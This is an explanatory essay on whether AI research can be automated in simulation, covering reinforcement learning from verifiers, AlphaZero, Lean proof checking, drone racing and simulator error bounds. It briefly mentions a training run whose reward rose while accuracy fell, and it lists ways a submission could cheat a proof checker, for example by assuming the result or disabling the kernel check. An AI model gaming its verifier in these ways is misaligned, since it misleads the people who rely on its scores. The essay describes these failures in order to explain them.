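# Can AI research and development be automated in simulation, without real-world feedback or domain experts?

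## The question and the terms it needs

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from collecting data and writing code to inventing new training methods. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of this work. The leading AI companies already use their models for part of it. In some forecasts, AI systems improve their successors inside a data centre, using tests that computers run and score, until those successors surpass people in fields such as biology and business. Others who follow the subject closely think AI systems can only gain such skill from real-world use and from domain experts.

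Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debate this question in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk magazine in April 2025. Cotra was then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton University. Narayanan thinks the external world limits how fast AI can develop. A booking agent or a self-driving car improves by failing under real conditions, its makers have to wait for those failures to accumulate, and the public may not want to be test subjects. He thinks a system can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing out each one, but it will often have to learn them inside real organisations doing real tasks. There it gets real-world feedback, which is information about success that comes from the thing itself (a road, a cell, a customer) rather than from a model of it.

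Cotra says companies are aiming for a general system that learns new tasks from very few examples, and she fears they might build it almost entirely through transfer from "internal deployment and simulated environments". Transfer means that learning one kind of task helps with another. A simulated environment is a software world in which an AI system acts and receives a score without affecting anything outside it. In her illustration, which uses made-up figures, ten million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real-world examples needed to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. This would be a gain in sample efficiency, which means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Earlier products would have given outsiders no warning of this gain.

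Narayanan thought this unlikely, because "much of the learning has to happen through deployment". He said the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world capability developed purely or mostly in a lab, such as self-driving, wedding planning, or drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. He would also count strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, truly convincing simulations, or an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

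Testers could not easily measure transfer in the models of the day because, as Cotra pointed out, they would need to know what a system was trained on, and the companies do not publish that. Older and narrower systems are more useful here because their makers often described the training in detail and somebody then tested the system outside its training environment.

### Two claims that travel together

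Forecasts of rapid self-improvement tend to combine two claims. The first is that AI research can run without outside feedback, and the second is that the resulting systems would be superhuman in biology, business and other fields. The second doesn't follow from the first, because fully automated AI research could still produce systems that are poor at running a shop.

The claims need to be kept apart because an experiment on a language model inside a data centre tests the real object, while an experiment on a simulated cell does not. Cotra's phrase "internal deployment" partly reflects this distinction, because a model that helps engineers train the next model is in real use and gets real feedback, though only about one line of work.

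*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found the same division among experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some thought it self-evident that a system highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected research skill to fall far short of that unless companies also made costly efforts to gather data and adapt their systems to each field. Toner and colleagues call this "last-mile" data, and observe that AI companies are well placed to collect it about their own work but may struggle to get it for other fields. If the second group is right, a company could completely automate AI research and still have to wait for data from other fields before its systems could do well in them.

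The fastest version of the forecast is called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count nearly everything except the chips as software: the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the programs around it, the data, and the techniques for procuring data. The definition holds hardware constant but doesn't limit data from outside, so a company could be in the middle of such an explosion and still be paying chemists to write test questions.

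Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), expects data shortages to slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. After the explosion, he expects AI to learn most jobs in competitive industries within about a year. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automated AI research will not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields, because the necessary data will only appear once companies deploy AI across the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, suspects that models will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Cotra considers development with little real-world data plausible and dangerous, while Narayanan expects gradual change that depends on the pace of deployment. According to Transformer, the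 disagreement is mostly about timing, because both sides think AI still needs new discoveries but disagree about whether automated researchers would make them in months or people would have to wait years for them.

### How a system learns from a score

Much of the case for self-improvement in a data centre rests on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system makes attempts and a training program adjusts it towards those that score well. The score comes from a verifier, which can be a program, a model or a rubric. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training, compares RL with two other ways of refining a language model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples. Preference tuning adjusts it to score well with a judge trained on people's preferences. RL with verifiable rewards replaces that judge with a program, such as a test that a piece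 of code must pass or a check that an answer matches exactly.

Suppose that the task is to repair a faulty program, and that the verifier runs some tests and returns 1 if the repair passes all of them and 0 if it does not. The model makes eight attempts. Its output has an element of chance, so the attempts differ, and two of them pass. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, now compares each attempt with its own group. In the form that *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the comparison is:

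advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The average is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The training program changes the model's internal numbers to make the two passing attempts more likely and the six failures less likely, but it limits how much any one group of attempts can change the model. The model then tries this task again, along with thousands of others.

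The same advantage applies to every word of an attempt. If a successful repair included a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour as much as the line that fixed the fault. Training can separate the two only over many attempts, because detours also appear in failures. The update's only information about success is the verifier's single number, so a quality that the verifier does not check, such as whether a colleague could read the code, has no direct effect on what the model learns.

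The arithmetic changes with the number of successes:

| Attempts that pass | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A success is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one among the eight attempts. If all eight fail, every attempt's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, not even which attempt came closest. The same happens when all eight pass. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four RL methods in which a task with no correct attempts contributes nothing to the update.

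*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of attempts contains both passes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one attempt passes and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, about 90% of groups are mixed when p is one in four, below 8% when p is one in a hundred, and about 0.8% when p is one in a thousand. More attempts make a mixed group more likely as long as p is above zero, but they use more compute. If p is exactly zero, no number of attempts will produce a mixed group.

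Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this barrier on a small puzzle. The model sees a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and must give the path from the centre to a named tip. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on these puzzles, never found a correct path, either with plain RL or with three more elaborate methods that reward intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts. All four methods succeeded on a smaller star that the untrained model could already solve about one time in five. When half the training puzzles were replaced with easier ones, with five branches of five points each, the model learned to solve the hard ones using the same RL algorithm.

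Only some easier puzzles prepared the model for the hard version. Stars with only two branches taught it to look down two branches and stop, and stars with very short branches taught it to look up the answer without searching. Neither habit helped on the hard version. The problem is a toy one and the model is small, but the result shows that a system with a perfect verifier and unlimited practice can still depend on somebody's choice of tasks.

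That choice is one form of expert input, meaning the demonstrations, tasks, scoring rules or judgements of results provided by people skilled in a field. Software can supply some of it. Xia and colleagues, for example, train a second model to write hints for questions on which every attempt has failed, though this model works from a reference solution that the learner never sees. Large language models also seldom start from zero on a familiar kind of problem, because they have already trained on a large amount of human writing. That writing is also expert input, though indirect, and it is easy to overlook when a later stage of training uses none.

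### Where the score comes from

The procedure above is the same for any verifier. How much a high score matters outside the training run depends on which of three sources the verifier comes from.

The score can come from the rules of the task. The rules of chess define checkmate, so a program that applies them always identifies the winner correctly. A system that practices against such a verifier is practicing the task itself.

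The score can come from a model of the task. A driving simulator relies on its designers' equations for tyres and guesses about pedestrians, and a simulated shop uses programs in place of customers. A language model that marks essays against a rubric also produces this kind of score. These scores take little time and money to produce, but they are accurate about the world only to the extent that the model resembles it.

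The score can also come from the world, as when a car stays on the road, a cell dies or a customer pays. This feedback can't misrepresent the world, although a single result may be luck. It is slow, and mistakes made while getting it can be expensive. Narayanan emphasized the risk of expensive mistakes in the conversation with Cotra. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web, partly because a bad report does its reader little harm, while a bad purchase loses money.

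Many verifiers are exact about one thing and only a model of another. The tests in the program-repair example show exactly whether the code passes them, but they are only a model of what the program's users wanted.

Using a model to produce the score creates two problems. The first is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world. It can arise from simple inaccuracy, as when a real car slides because its tyres grip a little less than the simulated ones. The second is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. RL makes the score a target, since the training program strengthens whatever raises it, including behaviour that exploits an error in the verifier. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.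 More training can reduce the loss that comes from lack of skill, but it can make matters worse when the measure is faulty. Reed takes his title from Goodhart's law and predicts that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

### Four questions for each case

For decades, people have trained and programmed machines on artificial versions of real tasks, in games, vehicles, factories, laboratories and shops. We can compare these efforts by asking four questions about each.

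What a result shows depends on whether its score came from the rules, a model, or the real world. For example, success under fixed rules is weak evidence about fields that have no such rules.

Experts' contributions include work done before training began, such as building the simulator, choosing the tasks and deciding what would count as success. A system that learned without human demonstrations may still have learned in a simulator that specialists spent years building.

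Narayanan's test allows for a capability developed "mostly" in a lab, so applying it depends on how much real data was used. Measurements that engineers used to tune a simulator are real data, even if the system trained in it had no contact with the real machine. A few minutes of such measurements would support Cotra's worry, while millions of hours would support Narayanan.

The most informative real-world result is the first one, before anyone has repaired the faults it exposed, together with a record of how much repair was needed and how long it took.

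## Board games and formal mathematics, where the rules are the whole task

A chess program that practises in a data centre is playing the real game, so there is no sim-to-real gap. The same is true of formal mathematics, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These domains are the most favourable for learning without real-world feedback, and they have produced some of its clearest successes.

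### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is a program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. Until then, the strongest chess programs judged positions by hand-designed features, such as the safety of the king or the structure of the pawns. In Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked, and DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo began by learning from databases of games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero without hand-designed features or recorded games. It learned by self-play, meaning it played both sides of every practice game.

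AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network starts with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

To choose a move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the search has rarely tried. The shares of simulations that tried each available move form a second list of probabilities, π, which the program uses to pick its move. Because the simulations explore some of the consequences, π is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, p.

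When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the network's forecast of the result. The term −π · log p is the negative sum, over all moves, of each move's share in π times the logarithm of its probability in p. It is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to predict, without searching, what the search found after 800 simulations. In the last term, θ is the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a constant that controls how strongly training discourages large parameter values.

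Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search tries them 160, 560 and 80 times, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The term −π · log p is then about 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network estimated v at 0.1 and the player then won, the forecast error would add (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. Training therefore raises the probability of the second move and the estimated value of the position. The next search starts from better estimates and gives the network a better target, so the program can keep improving without a teacher.

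Self-play also avoids tasks that a system always fails or always passes. A player that faces itself wins as often as it loses at every stage, from random moves to superhuman play, so nobody has to supply easier or harder practice.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and then played matches of 100 games against a leading program:

| Game | Practice games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
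|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. The matches were the first time AlphaZero played opponents that had been trained or built differently, and it did not lose a game in chess. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because the network directed the search towards promising moves.

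People gave AlphaZero the complete rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. They also designed the network to fit a grid-shaped board, scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and set a maximum length after which a chess or shogi game counted as a draw. The search method and most of its settings came from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program that had also learned by self-play. None of this expert input was advice on how to play well, and AlphaZero discovered the twelve most common human chess openings on its own.

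AlphaZero depended on the rules of chess more than this list suggests. Because the rules define a win, nobody had to decide what good play was or judge the practice games. AlphaZero's success is therefore strong evidence that a system can do without experts' demonstrations when it has a definition of success.

### The weaknesses of KataGo

Perfect rules and unlimited practice don't guarantee that a program will master a game completely. KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also trains by self-play, is an example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

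The adversary wins by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The best-known trick involves a cyclic group, a chain of stones that closes into a ring. The attacker lets KataGo form the ring and then surrounds it, while KataGo keeps playing as if the stones were safe until it can no longer save them. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

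A likely reason is that self-play only produces positions that the player's own style leads to. The rules scored every practice game correctly, but those games rarely tested whether KataGo could defend itself against this kind of trap.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, in which the program practises against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites a post titled "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". Yet Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted even in versions trained to defend against their attack. Learning to resist specific examples of the attack was easier than learning a general defence.

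Learning in simulation gave KataGo superhuman average performance but did not make it reliable, which matters for any job where somebody may try to exploit the system. However, Wang and colleagues found the weakness inside a simulator, using an opponent with a different aim and no feedback from outside the game of Go.

### How a computer scores a proof

Mathematicians traditionally check proofs by reading them, which is slow and requires specialists. A proof assistant such as Lean checks them mechanically instead. Somebody first states the claim in Lean's formal language, using unambiguous definitions, and then a person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language. A core program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results, and it rejects the whole proof if any step does not.

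This makes Lean a verifier of the same kind as the rules of chess, provided nobody can cheat it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe several loopholes. A submission might use a placeholder that assumes the result, prove a different claim that looks similar, redefine a term so that the claim becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's check.

The organisation that develops Lean maintains a program called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator checks that the submitted claim, and every definition it depends on, exactly match a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the entire proof with the kernel, inside a sealed-off part of the computer. Users can then accept a proof without trusting its author or following the argument, though they still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the seal.

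Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof learned from such checks. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the method. According to the journal's press release at Nature Asia (2025), 80 million mathematical statements were first translated automatically into formal language, and the system then learned to find proofs of them by reinforcement learning. Automatic translation introduces mistakes, but they do limited harm in training because a mistranslated statement is still a definite claim, and Lean can still check a proof of it correctly.

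AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Google DeepMind (2024) said that this was equivalent to a silver medal and that no AI system had reached that level before.

AlphaProof depended on human work more than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero generated its own chess positions through self-play, but a prover needs statements worth proving, and automatic translation has to start from mathematics that people have already written. Lean's standard library, Mathlib, also contains definitions and theorems that people formalised over many years. AlphaProof used no laboratory measurements or customer feedback, so it didn't need real-world data the way a robot would, but it drew on a lot of expert input.

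### Where the field stands in late 2026

Language models have since moved from school competitions to research problems. One measure is FrontierMath, a problem set from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, now has 43 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that the most difficult would take a researcher in the relevant field several days. The problems have known answers, so a computer can mark the final answer without checking the argument.

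Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the later GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next flagship model, reports 98% and calls the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected errors in the set in June 2026.

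OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had withheld and 25% of those OpenAI could access. The samples are small, but they give no sign that access inflated that model's score.

Astra did much worse on unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of problems associated with Paul Erdős. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 open conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A submission counted only if Comparator accepted a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A pre-release version of Astra settled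 two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

At $300 an attempt, this works out at roughly $10,000 per solution. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000. One of the five solutions disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean.

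It is unclear how much of this ability comes from automatic verifiers. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and pre-training includes human mathematical writing. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave the models an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. AlphaProof is better evidence than Astra of what a system can learn from practice against a proof checker, though Astra better indicates how far a system can now go with every available resource.

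In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another, unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, and a family may contain several proofs or consequences of one main result. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

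Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was concerned about the majority of results that Lean had not checked. He expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

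### What a proof checker cannot settle

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the formal statement expresses the question people meant to ask. Google DeepMind and outside contributors had already formalised most of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, but software translated 18 of them. Bloom had to check that each of those translations was faithful, because Comparator would have accepted a correct proof of a badly translated conjecture.

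Even a careful translator may have to choose between meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI system's work on an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers. "Density" has several technical definitions, and the system disproved the statement under one and proved it under another, while a third version remained open. Lean could certify both results, but only mathematicians could decide whether they answered Erdős's question.

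Formal mathematics differs from chess in how the rules relate to the goal. Chess players want checkmate as the rules define it, while a mathematician wants to answer a question that the formal statement models, usually very well.

Checking a proof also doesn't establish whether the result is new or important. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, and that Lean had verified just one. Bloom's benchmark avoids the problem by having an expert choose important questions in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it therefore measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, which is often the harder part of mathematical research.

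Readers also can't tell from a valid proof how somebody obtained it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can check individual successes but can't judge what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

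These gaps matter for forecasts of self-improvement. A system could prove millions of theorems in a data centre and have each proof scored correctly, but it could not learn from those scores which theorems mathematicians would care about. It would have to learn that from what it had read or from people.

### Exact rules, cheap attempts and an unambiguous score

AlphaZero's search worked because it used the exact rules of each game. Each simulation looked several moves ahead, and every position it reached could occur in a real game. If AlphaZero had used an approximate model of chess, errors would have accumulated at each step, and the search might have trained the network towards moves that fail on a real board. Lean gives a prover the same assurance, because a step that the kernel accepts stays valid no matter how many later steps build on it.

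These systems could also make many attempts quickly and without doing harm. During its nine hours of training, AlphaZero completed about 1,360 chess games a second, or 44 million in total. Played one after another at an hour each, they would take about 5,000 years. A lost practice game or a failed proof uses electricity and computer time but damages nothing, so these systems could fail far more often than a surgeon or a self-driving car can. Attempts at research problems are more expensive, as the cost of the Erdős solutions shows, but they also harm no one when they fail.

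Of these conditions, the unambiguous score is the hardest to replace with human judgement. First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, used ordinary written proofs instead of Lean. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the test's second round, 30 expert referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The referees could also judge originality and the quality of the writing, which Lean does not assess. But their verdicts were partly subjective, and the organisers would have to repeat the refereeing for every new system. Expert referees could not assess enough proofs for training on the scale of AlphaProof's 80 million statements.

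## Racing drones and self-driving cars trained in simulation

Drones and cars trained in a simulator face the sim-to-real gap, which chess and formal mathematics avoid. Engineers closed the gap in drone racing with very little real data. Simulated practice is just as easy to generate for cars, but Google and later Waymo took about 14 years to accumulate a million driverless miles.

### How Swift learned to race

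Drone-racing pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 km/h, guided by video from an on-board camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that used only its on-board sensors and computer to race three human champions on a real track.

Swift has a perception system and a control policy. The perception system combines camera images with readings from a motion sensor to estimate the drone's position, speed and orientation. This estimate drifts at high speed, so a neural network finds the corners of the gates in each image, and the system uses the corners to correct the estimate. The control policy is a much smaller neural network that converts the estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

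Kaufmann and colleagues trained the control policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They rewarded the drone for moving closer to the next gate, keeping its camera pointed at the gate and steering smoothly, and penalized it for crashing. One hundred simulated drones flew at the same time and together completed 100 million steps in 50 minutes on a single workstation.

Swift learned without human demonstrations, but it depended on drone specialists, who had put a lot of knowledge into the simulator that produced its score. The simulator had equations for lift, drag, the motors and the battery's falling voltage. It also reproduced the quirks of the real drone's flight-control software, predicting the commands to each motor with less than 1% error.

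### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Even with this simulator, a policy trained only in simulation flies poorly on a real drone. Real air and motors behave a little differently from the simulated ones, and motion blur causes errors in the perception system's estimate of where the drone is.

Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the first version of the policy on the real track. External motion-capture cameras measured the drone's exact position, and the policy used those measurements in place of the drone's own estimate. Three flights, lasting about 50 seconds in total, supplied the data for two corrections:

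- To correct the physics, the researchers compared the drone's real acceleration with the simulator's prediction at 800 to 1,000 moments. In later training, the simulator looked up the five recorded moments most similar to the current one and adjusted its prediction accordingly.
- To correct perception, they compared the drone's estimates of its own position, speed and orientation with the motion-capture measurements. These errors had an element of chance, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that could generate many plausible patterns of error.

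The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of real flights and retraining made almost no difference.

Swift relied on more than fifty seconds of real data. The researchers also used recorded flights on the race track to set the simulator's aerodynamic coefficients, and logs from real drones to model the motors and battery. Still, nearly all of the control policy's training took place in simulation.

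The human pilots had a week to practise on the track. Swift then won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Vanover and Bitmatta had won international titles, and Schaepper was a three-time Swiss champion. Swift also recorded the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time.

Swift had some physical advantages. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots average 220, and its motion sensor measured the drone's acceleration, which pilots on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

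Eight of Swift's ten losses involved a collision, four with a gate and four with the opponent. The policy received no information about the other drone, so it flew just as fast when it had a comfortable lead. It was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works. A change in lighting could also make its perception system fail.

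Swift comes close to meeting Narayanan's test, which requires a real-world capability developed mostly in a lab, but its capability is narrow. Swift raced on the same track where its developers had measured the simulator's errors, and they would have had to do new work before it could race in a different building.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers can also prepare a policy for the real world without measuring real conditions so closely. In domain randomisation, they randomly vary the simulator's properties during training, such as the drone's weight or the noise in its sensors. The policy has to cope with the whole range, and if that range includes the real values, the policy may work on real hardware straight away.

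A policy trained this way for many possible drones can't exploit the exact properties of one. The method also requires an expert to decide which properties to vary and by how much, and random variation offers little protection against effects that the simulator leaves out.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's method with three alternatives in simulation, where they could change one condition at a time. The alternatives were two policies, one trained with domain randomisation and one without, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. All four completed the course under idealised conditions. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic perception errors, the three alternatives couldn't finish a single lap, while Swift's method succeeded in every setting.

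The comparison gave Swift an advantage, since only its policy had trained on real measurements. When the researchers gave them the same data on perception errors, the alternatives completed more of the course, but Swift's method was still the only one to complete it reliably. Racing is an unusually hard test of domain randomisation, because a drone cannot fly cautiously at its physical limits.

Simulator-trained drones later raced outside the laboratory. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a public competition in Abu Dhabi, using a single camera and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

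### How errors in a simulator add up

A small error matters more in a long task than in a short one. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's performance in a simulator can differ from its performance in the world. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a policy that earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step:

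|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γε_T ÷ (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the total reward the policy can expect in the world, and V̂ is the total it can expect in the simulator. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The effective horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter and is also the highest total the policy could earn.

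The other two symbols stand for the simulator's errors. ε_R is its largest error in the reward for any step. ε_T is its largest error in predicting the next state, calculated by adding up the sizes of its errors in the probabilities of all possible next states. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, because a simulator that gives one state too much probability must give others too little. If ε_T is 0.002, the simulator misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability at each step.

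Suppose the simulator's rewards are exactly right, ε_T is 0.002 and γ is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The bound is 0.99 × 0.002 ÷ (2 × 0.01²), or 9.9. The highest possible total is 100, so an error of one part in a thousand at each step could change the result by about a tenth of that maximum.

If the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, the bound on the loss rises to 999 out of a possible 1,000, so the simulator guarantees almost nothing. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the loss grows with the square of the effective horizon. A longer task has more steps at which the simulator can be wrong, and each mistake can affect more of the later steps. Errors about rewards are less serious because the loss they cause grows only in proportion to the horizon.

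Lobel and Parr found that the original formula is too pessimistic about long tasks. It adds up the errors as if the simulator could eventually misplace more than 100% of the probability. They derived a replacement that nobody can tighten further under the same assumptions:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε_T ÷ 2))

With the same simulator error as before, the two formulas give:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible total | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
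|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

Even under the better formula, an error of one part in a thousand could account for half the possible reward in the longer task. These figures compare how the same policy performs in the simulator and in the real world. If engineers choose the policy that does best in the simulator, it can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice as much.

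The bound describes the worst case, where a single slip leaves the policy unable to earn any more reward. A drone that flies into a gate is close to this case, but a car that drifts a few centimetres off the centre of its lane can steer back. The survey also points out that the lemma uses the simulator's largest error across all situations, which engineers can't easily measure.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress has to come from how engineers train a simulator, since better analysis can't tighten the bound. Swift's developers had already taken a practical step of this kind by measuring the simulator's errors along the path their own policy flew, where accuracy mattered most. The test flights were also short, at about 17 seconds each, and the policy could correct its course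 throughout.

### GIGAFLOW and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

A driver has to deal with other people as well as physics, and no engineer can write an equation for what a pedestrian will do. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, tried to avoid this problem with self-play, the method behind AlphaZero. Their simulator at Apple, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. One neural network controls all of them and learns from their combined experience.

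A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost less than $8,000.

Copies of a single driver could easily have become too used to one another, so the researchers gave each simulated road user its own randomly chosen weights for the parts of the reward, such as reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. As a result, some became cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. None could observe another's weights, so each had to learn to drive without knowing the others' intentions.

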